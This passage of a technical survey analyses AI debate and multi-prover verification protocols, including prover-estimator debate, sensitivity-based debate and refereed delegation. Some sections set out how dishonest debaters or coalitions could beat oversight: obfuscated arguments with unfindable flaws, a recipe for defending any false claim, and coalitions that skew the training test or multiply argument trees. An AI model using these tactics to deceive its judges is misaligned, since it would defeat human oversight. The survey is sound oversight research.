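| 5 | 32 | 1 in 32 | 80ε |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 5,120ε |

The last column grows because a dishonest Alice has more combinations of answers that might pass by luck. With ten pairs, ε has to be below about one in five million to keep her chance under 0.1%.

The protocol works whether the liar commits first or last. If Alice is lying, Bob can expose her because he has her book. If Bob is lying, he has Alice's book but does not know which questions she received. An honest debater in an ordinary AI debate has no such book, and the completeness and soundness guarantees do not provide one.

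### What more provers add

Two alternating provers can decide exactly the problems in NP when the answers are short and there are few coin tosses. If the answers and the number of coin tosses may grow polynomially, the provers can decide the problems in NEXP.

For more provers, Kiwi and colleagues use the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that begins with NP. Problems at level 1 have the form "there exists x", those at level 2 have the form "there exists x such that for all y", and each further level adds another alternation. Their main result is that k alternating provers, with short answers and few coin tosses, can decide exactly the problems at level k − 1, so three provers can decide those at level 2. Every level lies inside PSPACE, where the number of alternations may grow with the length of the question.

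The theorem falls one level short because each prover answers only one question, so the judge needs an extra prover to check that the others' answers are consistent with a fixed table. If the judge could put several questions to each strategy, as if looking up entries in such a table, k strategies would reach level k.

The model's power comes from the alternation between teams, not from the number of provers. A hundred provers who all argue for "yes" under the same limits can still handle only problems in NP, because their strategies are short enough for one written proof to list them all. A dishonest team therefore gains nothing in this model merely by adding members. The outcome depends on which strategies each member knows when it commits to its own.

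Above the first level of the hierarchy, no level's protocols can guarantee either that they never reject a true claim or that they never accept a false one, unless the hierarchy has fewer distinct levels than complexity theorists believe. Requiring either guarantee lowers the level of problems a protocol can decide by at least one.

The results also depend on the provers having no secrets about their strategies. If Alice's book gives only probabilities, and she draws her answers at random after Bob has read it, Bob can no longer report what she would say. Kiwi and colleagues prove that with two randomising provers, short answers and few coin tosses, the judge can decide only problems in P, which it can solve without any provers.

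The proof shows that the judge can calculate the contest's outcome without the provers. The judge's chance of accepting depends only on how likely each prover is to give each answer to each question. With short answers and few coin tosses, there are only polynomially many of these probabilities. Finding Alice's best choice against Bob's best reply is then a linear program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

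Randomness does not help cooperating provers, because they share a goal and could do at least as well by always using the best of their possible random draws. It matters when teams compete because it hides a liar's exact answers from the honest side. Liars who hide a clash on a random border exploit the same weakness in cross-examination.

Kiwi and colleagues proved their main theorem for any fixed number of provers, so it is one of the few exact results about many participants divided into two sides. However, the proof uses tests for cooperating provers that are built with algebraic methods like those behind MIP = NEXP, so it does not cover a judge who relies on human judgement.

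### Teammates with correlated answers

Two liars might coordinate better than silent teammates can, even if they cannot send each other messages. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) studies this possibility. Alice₀ and Alice₁ argue for "yes", while Bob₀ and Bob₁ argue for "no". The verifier sends each of the four a private question, receives one answer from each, and decides.

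Each team may use any no-signalling strategy, in which the probabilities of one member's answers do not depend on the question its teammate received. Neither member can therefore use the strategy to send a message, but their answers can still be correlated in ways that would ordinarily require communication.

For example, suppose that the verifier sends each Alice a random bit, and each replies with a bit. The replies must differ if both questions are 1 and match in the other three cases. Silent teammates can pass at most three times out of four, for instance by always replying 0. A no-signalling strategy can pass every time:

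| Question to Alice₀ | Question to Alice₁ | Replies, each with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 |

In every row, each Alice replies 0 or 1 with equal probability, so she learns nothing about the other question from her own reply. Producing these pairs of replies would still require some hidden communication.

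The study of no-signalling provers grew out of quantum information. Provers who share entangled particles can coordinate better than silent ones without sending messages. No-signalling strategies include everything entangled provers can do and are easier to analyse. So a verifier who withstands a dishonest no-signalling team also withstands an entangled team or a silent one.

Gutoski proved that a verifier questioning two competing teams, each a pair of no-signalling provers, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. The verifier can decide the same problems with a single round of questions to one no-signalling pair without opponents, or to two competing provers without teammates. Splitting each side into two provers therefore doesn't let the verifier decide more problems in this setting. With an ordinary pair of provers who cannot communicate, the verifier can decide every problem in NEXP.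 A small improvement in how well liars can coordinate may therefore cancel the benefit of questioning them separately.

To prove the upper limit, Gutoski gives a method for finding nearly optimal strategies. It starts with random answers and repeatedly shifts probability towards the answers that would have done better against the other team's best reply. During the search, a team may break the no-signalling rule, but the penalty is large enough to cancel any benefit. Many parts of the calculation can run in parallel, so the whole search needs only polynomial memory, even though the table of questions and answers is exponentially large.

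The result covers only two provers per team and two turns, a question and an answer. Gutoski had no way to combine the separate answer probabilities of three provers into a valid joint strategy. With more turns, the method no longer has the limits on penalties and losses that keep the search accurate. Gutoski could not rule out that a third prover or a third message would be enough to reach EXP. The theorem therefore does not apply to a coalition of three liars or to a debate with several rounds.

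### Team games that no program can solve

So far, every exchange has had a limited length. Removing the limit makes team games far harder than contests between two players who see everything. *Toward a General Complexity Theory of Motion Planning* (Demaine, Hendrickson and Lynch, 2020) compares games in which players steer robots through mazes that change as the robots pass. In the team version, each player sees only the parts of the maze that their own robot can reach. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a player or team can force a win in the hardest games of each type.

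| Length of the game | One player | Two players who see everything | Two teams with hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial limit | NP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| No such limit | PSPACE | EXP | Undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no program can give the right answer for every game, however much time and memory it has. *Characterizing the Decidability of Finite State Automata Team Games with Communication* (Coulombe and Lynch, 2022) studies a simpler game that is also undecidable. Two teammates face one adversary, and all three enter bits into a machine with finitely many states. In each round, the adversary sees the machine's state and enters two bits. Each teammate sees one of them and enters a bit that the other teammate does not see. The team wins if the machine reaches any state in a given set.

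Such a small machine can produce an undecidable game because each teammate's move can depend on everything that teammate has seen since the start, and this private history can grow forever. The adversary can therefore test the teammates on a computation of unlimited length.

In outline, each teammate recites a record of the computation, one symbol at a time, and the adversary controls how fast each of them progresses. Neither teammate knows how far the other has got. If they are at the same step, the machine checks that their symbols match. If one is a step ahead, the machine checks that this step follows from the one before. Only a correct record is sure to pass every check, so the team can force a win exactly when the computation halts. A program that could always determine whether the team can win would therefore solve the halting problem.

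The verifier in MIP = NEXP also compares answers from provers who cannot talk to each other. A verifier can use such comparisons to check an exponentially long record if there is a length limit, or a record of any length if there is none.

Letting the teammates communicate can make the game decidable, but only if they can communicate enough. Coulombe and Lynch measure this by the number of bits each teammate can send to the other per round.

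| Private communication between teammates | Can a program decide whether the team can force a win? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Less than one bit per round on average in each direction | No |
| One bit every round in one direction, none in the other | Yes, with exponential memory |
| One bit every round in both directions | Yes, with polynomial memory |

In the decidable cases, the teammates exchange their bits after seeing the adversary's move and before making their own. Each teammate then needs only one bit to pass on everything it has just seen. Both know the machine's state and can predict each other's moves, so they act as one player with complete information. Their best move depends only on the current state and the adversary's two bits. For a machine with ten states, this leaves 4⁴⁰ (roughly a trillion trillion) possible joint strategies, which a program can check one at a time.

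Below that rate, a designer can build the game so that the teammates need the whole channel just to avoid losing. Suppose the teammates can exchange one bit each in 99 of every 100 rounds. In those 99 rounds, the game requires each teammate to enter the bit that the adversary has just shown the other, so they must use every message to pass on these bits. In the remaining round, they play the original game without communication, so the whole game is still undecidable.

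The same trick could limit a coalition in a debate if the judge knew exactly how much its members could communicate. Each liar would have to repeat random information given to a partner, which would use up the channel between them. But if the liars had another channel, or more capacity than the designer expected, they could use the extra capacity to coordinate their answers.

If an AI debate has a fixed number of rounds and limited messages, a program could in principle determine whether the liars have a strategy that always wins by trying every combination of strategies. No general method can determine this for every open-ended protocol in which separated liars face an honest debater who sees everything. Letting the liars share everything can make the question decidable, but it also makes them at least as strong, since they can ignore any message that does not help.

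Coulombe and Lynch proved their theorems for teams of two. They expect games with larger teams to be undecidable whenever at least two members lack complete information, but have not proved it. They also leave open the case in which one teammate can send a bit every round and the other can reply only occasionally, though they conjecture that it is decidable.

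## Recursive debate when debaters have limited computing power

Most theorems about competing provers assume they have unlimited computing power, so an honest prover can find any flaw that exists. Real AI systems have limited computing power and can't find every flaw. A recursive debate splits a claim into subclaims and continues on one of them until it reaches one the judge can decide. A dishonest debater can exploit the limit on computing power by splitting an easy question into hard subclaims. Both debaters then know that at least one subclaim is false, but neither can tell which.

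### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debates, the honest debater can tell which count is false because anyone can count the primes in a short range. But Barnes and colleagues used rules under which an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it, so they already expected trouble with arguments too big for either debater to understand.

Counting factors instead of primes causes this problem. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. Suppose Alice claims that the number has no factors except 1 and itself. She picks a number X such that a factor seems as likely to lie below it as above it, and claims that there are none below X and none above X. Bob knows that at least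 one of these claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor, but nobody has published a feasible way to factor the number.

Bob has no difficulty with the same debate over a small number. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were not, its smallest factor above 1 would be at most 89, so she splits her claim in two, saying that there are no factors from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. Bob tries all 88 candidates, finds that 83 divides 8,051, and challenges her claim about the upper range. But each extra digit roughly triples the number of candidates, and RSA-2048 has about 10³⁰⁸ of them.

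Bob could present his own argument, made up of the fast test and a proof that the test is reliable. Alice can then copy his complaint, saying that some step of his proof must be wrong although she can't tell which. If the judge checks a step, it will be correct in Bob's argument and almost always correct in Alice's. Barnes and Christiano doubted that factoring would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in a short proof. But they found no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments in their physics debates. Honest arguments were also long, with about 30 claims before the debaters had expanded half of the tree, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

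They also give a recipe for defending any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. One of these must be false. She then picks B and C in the same way and replaces her two claims with four:

1. B implies A.
2. "B implies A" implies A.
3. C implies "A implies F".
4. "C implies 'A implies F'" implies "A implies F".

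In logic, an implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. Exactly one of the four claims is therefore false, whatever the truth about A, B and C.

| A | B or C | The false claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | 3 |
| True | C is false | 4 |
| False | B is true | 1 |
| False | B is false | 2 |

A debater who can't determine whether A, B and C are true sees four claims, each with a 25% chance of being false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. Cross-examination doesn't help, because Alice can commit to every claim at the start and never change her answers.

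Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either small enough for the debaters to search completely or robust enough that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. Later protocols rely on one of these conditions.

The exception would be if Bob could show that Alice is bluffing. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) suggests that Bob could multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the result. If the copy says there is no factor in an interval where Bob has put one, he has shown that Alice makes such claims without knowing whether they are true. A reader objected that the copy could just answer "I don't know", and the reply conceded that nobody had a way to prove that Bob's problem and the original were equally hard. Bob also can't always create a problem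 with a solution that only he knows. For example, a proof-of-work puzzle asks for an input that a scrambling function turns into a prescribed kind of output, and making a solved example can be as hard as solving the puzzle.

### Arguments short enough to write out

Doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 method by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, deals with small arguments. It is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. Even against a liar with unlimited time, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, and the judge needs much less. With cross-examination, Alice has to write out the whole argument before Bob names a wrong step.

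This rule prevents the factoring trick. Alice would have to write out a check of every candidate factor to support her claim step by step, which is impossible in the space allowed, while Bob can write out the fast test.

The protocol covers problems whose solutions a patient person could verify by reading a complete argument of polynomial length. Alice may also propose the solution herself. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and Alice must plan a literature review, justify the plan, and carry it out. Suppose she excludes a study and predicts that 75% of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes the prediction, people rate that one study, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%. In the theorem, the honest debaters receive the solution as an input, so the theorem guarantees that they can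 defend a good plan efficiently, but not that they can find one.

When human judgements vary like this, the answer must not depend too sharply on them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that if the probability of each judgement shifts slightly, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times as much. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of K, but not with the length of the argument. With the constants in their protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million ratings even when K is 1. The theorem therefore shows how the number of ratings grows, but the protocol is not practical for panels of raters.

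Having to write everything out is a more basic limit. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that people can't check. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain in terms a person can judge, so the full explanation has a million steps. With recursion, Alice writes out her own 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and she explains only that one, for a total of 2,000. But as "Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments" points out, even this two-level debate fails if Alice fills her 1,000 steps with answers that neither debater can check. Bob would again know that something was wrong without knowing where.

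### Estimating where the flaw is

In prover-estimator debate, Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected version of the protocol, which first appeared in 2025.

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with Bob's probability produces a "yes" or a "no", and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
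2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities gives provisional answers to the subclaims, and so to the claim. Alice gains if Bob's new estimates differ from his old one in the direction she named, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
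5. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round. After d levels, human judgement takes the place of Bob's estimates.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she gains nothing on average. A flaw that nobody can find therefore helps Bob, rather than helping Alice as it does in ordinary recursive debate.

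The same rule hurts an honest Alice whose argument is fragile. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can again say that exactly one is false, so the conclusion must be false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but his probability for any subclaim Alice might choose is off by only ten percentage points.

To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, even if the errors are coordinated. When a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and replaced the conditional probabilities with the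 overall probability of each subclaim.

To make up for the errors Bob can hide in this way, the protocol raises the stakes by a factor of ρ at each level. If Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and has a stable argument, she can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), regardless of Bob's strategy or computing power. Many mathematical proofs are not stable, since one false step can ruin them, so the protocol may reject a correct proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

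Stability is not needed to stop a dishonest Alice. For any strategy she might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average payoff to at most

P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. Whether or not her argument is stable, then, Alice does better on average by answering correctly, apart from that margin.

This guarantee is weaker than the usual form of soundness in two ways. It holds on average over a set of questions, so Bob may lose on particular ones. Bob also gets to choose his strategy after Alice has fixed hers, as in a Stackelberg game. The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting estimates that Alice could tell apart from the truth, but this procedure needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. The proof therefore shows only that a suitable strategy exists, and training has to find one. Brown-Cohen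 and colleagues recommend several training updates for Bob after each update for Alice, so that he has time to adapt.

The estimate of Bob's effort counts how often he consults Alice's strategy. It is proportional to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question. The factor that depends on q is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten, because Bob has to consider every combination. The margin η also has to be small. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, limiting Alice's errors to 10% of questions at equilibrium makes 1/η² about 42 billion. These are upper limits, so Bob may need less. Still, his effort is "comparable" to Alice's only in the sense that it does not grow very rapidly as questions get longer.

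### Making fragile arguments lose

A later protocol gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of stable arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* measures an argument's fragility by its fractional block sensitivity, which equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable. Bob can calculate this value from the form of the argument without knowing which subclaims are true.

To do so, he gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more. If reversing Alice's answers to some set of subclaims would change her conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that satisfies this rule. The debate then has these moves:

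1. Alice answers the question, splits it into subclaims and answers those. Her answers must support her conclusion, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If it exceeds a limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and Alice defends her answer to it in the same way.
4. After d levels, a human judge checks the last subclaim.

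If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would change it, so the weights of those answers add up to at least 1. The weights of all her answers add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ, even though he doesn't know which answers are false.

For example, Alice might say that a statistical assumption is sound because most of the 99 papers on it are correct and support it. If she says that 66 do when no more than 49 do, at least 17 of the 66 answers are false. Checking one of the 66 at random then catches her with probability at least 17/66, slightly more than 1/4. If she says that only 50 do, a single false answer could mean there is no majority, and Bob might have to check all 50.

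| Papers that Alice says support the claim | False answers if there is no majority | Chance that one check finds one | Papers to check for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | At least 50 | At least 51% | 7 |
| 66 | At least 17 | At least 26% | 14 |
| 54 | At least 5 | At least 9% | 32 |
| 50 | At least 1 | At least 2% | 50 |

With a limit of ρ = 4, Alice can use the 66 papers but loses at once if she relies on 54 or 50, even when her claim is true. The rule shares this drawback with prover-estimator debate, but an honest Alice needs only one sufficiently robust argument.

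Over d levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false answer that the judge can recognise is at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and five levels, this bound is one in 1,024. Repeating the debate 4,714 times raises the chance of catching a dishonest Alice at least once to 99%. An honest Alice wins every time, so one loss is enough to reject her claim.

If each claim has 99 subclaims, a tree with five levels has 99⁵ claims at the bottom, or about 9.5 billion. The table compares three ways of checking the tree.

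| Method | Subclaims that Alice answers | Questions for human judges |
|---|---|---|
| People check every claim at the bottom | Over 9.5 billion | About 9.5 billion |
| Alice writes out the whole tree and Bob names one error | Over 9.5 billion | 1 |
| 4,714 debates, each along one random path | At most 2.3 million | 4,714 |

Doubly-efficient debate saves the most human labour, but the debaters have to work through the whole tree. The random paths require 4,714 human judgements but reduce Alice's work by a factor of about 4,000. This reduction depends entirely on ρ. If Alice could rely on 50 of the 99 papers at every level, Bob's chance in each debate could be as low as one in 50⁵ (about one in 312 million).

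Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works on every individual question, and Bob's method does not depend on Alice's strategy. Following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy for both debaters (best whatever the other does). Bob also doesn't have to assign a probability to every combination of answers. The weights could be hard to calculate for a complicated argument with many subclaims, but for a majority vote they follow from symmetry.

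*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. The proof combines Bob and the judge into a single checker that sees the whole tree and can ask for m human judgements. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is a set of claims at the bottom of the tree whose reversal would change the main answer, and the checker looks at any of them with probability at most m/ρ^d. A dishonest debater would lie about these claims. In a tree where ρ = 4 and d = 5, a checker that asks 100 questions has less than a 10% chance of noticing the lie. To be right 99% of the time, it needs at least 1,004 questions, compared with the 4,714 that the protocol uses.

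The count includes judgements that Bob predicts himself, which is why doubly-efficient debate can need only one question to the judge. The theorem also assumes that each claim at the bottom is about a different question. Within these limits, it rules out a more efficient way for Bob to search a fragile argument, and a better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

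### How much the judge has to read

The judge's reading is a much smaller obstacle than Bob's search. "Debate is efficient with your time", by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that the judge must read. This number grows only logarithmically with the length of the question, and the paper puts it at around 20 for a question of a million bits.

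The judge usually needs to read at least this many bits. The value of each bit can determine which bit the judge reads next, so across all possible values, a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different places. If changing any one of a million bits could change the answer, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose places at random and make errors a third of the time reduces this number by at most about three.

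These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Alice may have to write out an enormous calculation, and Bob has to find the error in it. If Bob's computing power were limited, an obfuscated argument would keep him from finding the error, and he would lose before the judge read anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters had limited resources.

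They also ask whether a third debater could reduce the number of bits. For questions in which every bit matters, the limit on how many places the judge can reach sets a minimum number of bits, regardless of how many debaters there are. A third debater could therefore only reduce the number of bits needed beyond that minimum. This is an inference from their proof, not a result they state.

### What a coalition adds

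The theorems about these protocols cover only two debaters. The merging argument extends them to a coalition of dishonest debaters by treating the coalition as one opponent, so all the claims about coalitions below are inferences from two-debater theorems. Whether a coalition gains by pooling its computing power depends on how much power the theorem already allows a single dishonest debater.

| Protocol | Liar's computing power in the theorem | Effect of pooling |
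|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Unlimited | None |
| Prover-estimator debate, liars as estimator | Unlimited | None |
| Prover-estimator debate, liars as prover | The standard for measuring Bob's effort | Bob needs more computing power |
| Fractional block sensitivity debate | Unlimited | None |
| Debate query complexity | Unlimited, as is the honest debater's | None in theory |

A single liar with unlimited time could do anything that four liars could do together. In doubly-efficient debate, a coalition may take years to devise a subtle error for its written argument, but Bob will still find it by repeating the calculation. In fractional block sensitivity debate, the coalition can choose its lies carefully, but the minimum probability that Bob's random choice reaches a lie stays the same.

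Prover-estimator debate is different because Bob's computing allowance depends on Alice's strategy. Suppose a designer gives Bob just enough computing power to face one liar, but he meets four who act as a single prover, so that each move takes four times as much computing. He can then consult their joint strategy only a quarter as often. Since the number of consultations is proportional to 1/η², the margin η doubles. In the earlier example, this raises the theorem's limit on errors from 10% of questions to 12%. Nine liars would raise it to 14%. The damage would therefore be modest if pooling only made each move take more computing.

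It could be much worse if the coalition knows something that Bob can't work out or learn by consulting its strategy. For example, one liar might have created the number whose factors are in dispute, and could tell the others which interval contains a factor. Bob's even-handed estimates would then no longer protect him. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, Alice earns 1/4,096 for a correct answer to the main question, and about 41 times as much for finding an error of one percentage point in Bob's last estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has worked, but a coalition that knew more than Bob could make this test unreliable by earning a high payoff while giving wrong answers.

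Liars can multiply arguments as well as computing power. The merging argument, which treats the liars as one opponent, works only if they present one argument. If four liars each defend a separate argument tree for the same false answer, Bob has to refute all four. The judge cannot simply choose one tree for each answer, because some supporters of a correct answer may be liars with bad arguments, and the judge might choose one of their trees.

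The extra work depends on the protocol. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob has to check four written arguments instead of one. If each has a million steps, he checks four million, and the judge looks at four disputed steps. In the five-level example with ρ = 4, he needs 4 × 4,714 = 18,856 debates for a 99% chance of refuting each tree. If the rules allowed only 4,714 debates in total, he would have about a 68% chance of refuting a given tree and, in the worst case, only about a 22% chance of refuting all four. Prover-estimator debate would require a separate set of estimates for each tree.

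Obfuscated arguments let liars do this multiplication with little computing power. Alice needs almost none to split the factoring question into intervals, and another liar can split it at different points. In ordinary recursive debate, four trees with 1,024 claims each would give Bob 4,096 claims to search, even if each tree contained only one error. Limiting each side's total number of claims would help only if an honest debater could still present a complete argument without sharing the limit with liars who give the same answer.

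A coalition has less to gain by attacking an honest Alice. In fractional block sensitivity debate, she wins on every path if she has a robust argument and knows the answers, so four dishonest challengers can take up four times as much of her time without improving their chances. In the example, she has to answer up to 495 subclaims per challenge, 99 at each of five levels. A designer would still have to limit the number of challenges, or the coalition could keep the debate from ending.

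For some robust arguments, the judge may not need an honest debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers calculations whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgements change. A single untrusted prover reports the judgements and proves that the result follows from them, and the verifier asks people about a random sample of those judgements. This doesn't rely on the prover's honesty, so it would also protect a judge when every debater is dishonest. Some of the protocols work against provers with unlimited computing power, but others rely on cryptography and assume that the prover runs in polynomial time, so the designer would have to allow for a coalition's combined computing power. All of them require a precise description of the whole calculation at the start, whereas in recursive debate Alice can decide how to split each claim as she goes.

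## Protocols that need only one honest participant

Most theorems about AI debate cover only two debaters, but research on outsourced computation has produced theorems about protocols that work with any number of participants, as long as at least one is honest. Companies now use such protocols to protect billions of dollars against attackers who can enter under as many names as they like. But the protocols settle disputes about calculations that any computer can repeat exactly, and human judgement cannot be repeated exactly.

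### Finding the first disputed step

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, consider a client who pays several cloud servers to run a computation that is too heavy for the client's own machine. At least one server is honest, but the client doesn't know which. If all the servers return the same result, it must be correct. If two of them differ, the client looks for the first step on which they disagree. In this protocol, called refereed delegation of computation, the client is the judge and the servers are the debaters.

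Suppose the computation has 1,024 steps and one of two servers makes a mistake at step 700. The servers agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one. The client asks both for the state halfway through, keeps the half in which they start to disagree, and repeats.

| Halving | Client asks for the state after step | Servers' answers | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Same | 513–1,024 |
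| 2 | 768 | Different | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Same | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Different | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Same | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Same | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Same | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Different | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Same | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Same | 700 |

The client then runs step 700 from the state both servers accept to see which server is right. A computation of ten billion steps would take only 34 halvings.

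The state of a computer can fill gigabytes, so the servers send a short fingerprint of it, called a hash. They hash each word of memory, then hash the results in pairs until a single hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove which word is stored at one address in a memory of about a million words, a server sends the word and 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree. The client recalculates the top hash from these and compares it with the one the server gave earlier.

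The method is secure only if nobody can find two different states with the same hash. A coalition's combined computing power therefore matters in principle, whereas doubly-efficient debate works even against liars with unlimited computing power. The longer journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), reports a prototype that checked Windows programs on live cloud servers. It also gives a one-round protocol that does not depend on hashing but covers only a narrower class of computations.

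### Why a lying majority does not help

Canetti and his co-authors extended the search to any number of servers. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes the procedure as follows.

1. The client collects the final states. If they are all the same, it accepts the result.
2. Otherwise, it searches for a step before which all the remaining servers agree and after which at least two differ.
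3. It checks that step as each server claims to have carried it out, and eliminates every server that got it wrong.
4. It repeats the process with the survivors until they all agree.

The honest server passes every check, and each round eliminates at least one liar. With p servers, the client therefore has the correct result after at most p rounds. The client never counts how many servers support a result, so a majority has no special weight. If nine liars report the same false steps, one check eliminates all nine.

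Liars can still waste time by making their mistakes at different steps, so that each round eliminates only one of them. 1,023 liars can then force 1,023 rounds, and the honest server has to take part in every one. Canetti and his co-authors also suggested simultaneously running a separate match between each pair of servers that disagree. This takes a single round, but the honest server has to play up to 1,023 matches at once.

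If every server lies, the survivors may agree on a false result. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert et al., 2019) pays two self-interested servers instead of relying on an honest one. Each server privately commits to a result. If the results match, both receive a small payment. If they differ, the client searches for the disputed step and pays the winner much more, while the loser gets nothing. Two servers that had agreed to skip the work and invent a result would therefore each gain by betraying the other. Telling the truth is the only equilibrium even if the servers can talk, but this no longer holds if they can make binding agreements to share the money. A coalition that shared its payments might stage a dispute between two false results to collect the larger prize.

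### One attacker with many identities

Computing on a blockchain such as Ethereum is expensive because a large network of computers repeats every operation. An optimistic rollup moves the work to ordinary computers. Somebody posts a result, and the blockchain accepts it unless somebody else disputes it within a set period, usually a week. The blockchain judges any dispute. Anyone may enter, so one attacker can enter a thousand times under false names. This is called a Sybil attack, and it is a serious problem for such blockchains.

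Nehab and Teixeira explain why a simple knockout tournament fails, even though the false entrants would mostly eliminate one another. Suppose the correct result is 42 and a dishonest entrant also submits 42. If the dishonest entrant represents that result in a match, it can give false intermediate states and lose on purpose, which eliminates the correct result. If the honest entrant plays separately, the two may later meet with no difference between their results to search for. If the judge puts them on one team, they can disagree about the intermediate states and stall the search.

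Permissionless Refereed Tournaments (PRT) requires each entrant to post, along with its result, a computation hash, which is the root of a Merkle tree that contains the state after every step. All entrants with the same hash form one team, and any member can answer for it. Every answer has to fit the hash, so the judge can reject false ones. A liar on the honest team therefore cannot make the team lose as long as an honest member replies in time.

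The tournament works like this:

1. The judge sorts the entrants into teams and pairs the teams.
2. In each match, both teams reveal the two hashes below the top of their trees. If the left-hand hashes match, the search moves to the right half, and otherwise to the left half.
3. When the search reaches the first state that differs, the judge checks the step that leads to it and eliminates a team that got it wrong. A team that doesn't answer in time also loses.
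4. The winners go on to the next round until one claim is left.

The correct claim wins all its matches. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of teams, rounded up, so doubling the number of false claims means the honest team must win one more match.

Hashing the state after every step is slow, so in practice the entrants first hash it only occasionally. In Nehab and Teixeira's larger test, entrants hashed it every 2²⁴ (about 17 million) steps. Once a match had narrowed the dispute to one of these intervals, the teams posted hashes at shorter intervals within it. The process had four stages in total. If teammates disagree about the finer hashes, the match turns into a smaller tournament.

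Nehab and Teixeira tested the protocol on a program that calculated the electricity bills of 100 households in 10.2 billion instructions. One honest participant faced 300 dishonest ones, some of which changed the meter readings and some the final bills. The honest participant won after nine rounds. The tournament took 128 minutes with all 301 participants sharing one 48-core computer, and they estimated that it would take 72 minutes if each had its own core. Making the first hash raised the computing time from 109 to 250 seconds. The dishonest participants followed fixed scripts, so the guarantee against cleverer ones comes from the proof.

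### Knockout or all-play-all

The table compares the three formats for one honest entrant and 1,023 entrants with different false claims.

| Format | Matches in total | Honest entrant's matches | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One elimination at a time | Up to 1,023 joint searches | Up to 1,023 | Up to 1,023 |
| All-play-all | 523,776 | 1,023 | 1 |
| Knockout | 1,023 | 10 | 10 |

A match in the electricity test took about eight minutes. At that rate, an honest machine playing one match at a time would need nearly six days for the all-play-all and 80 minutes for the knockout.

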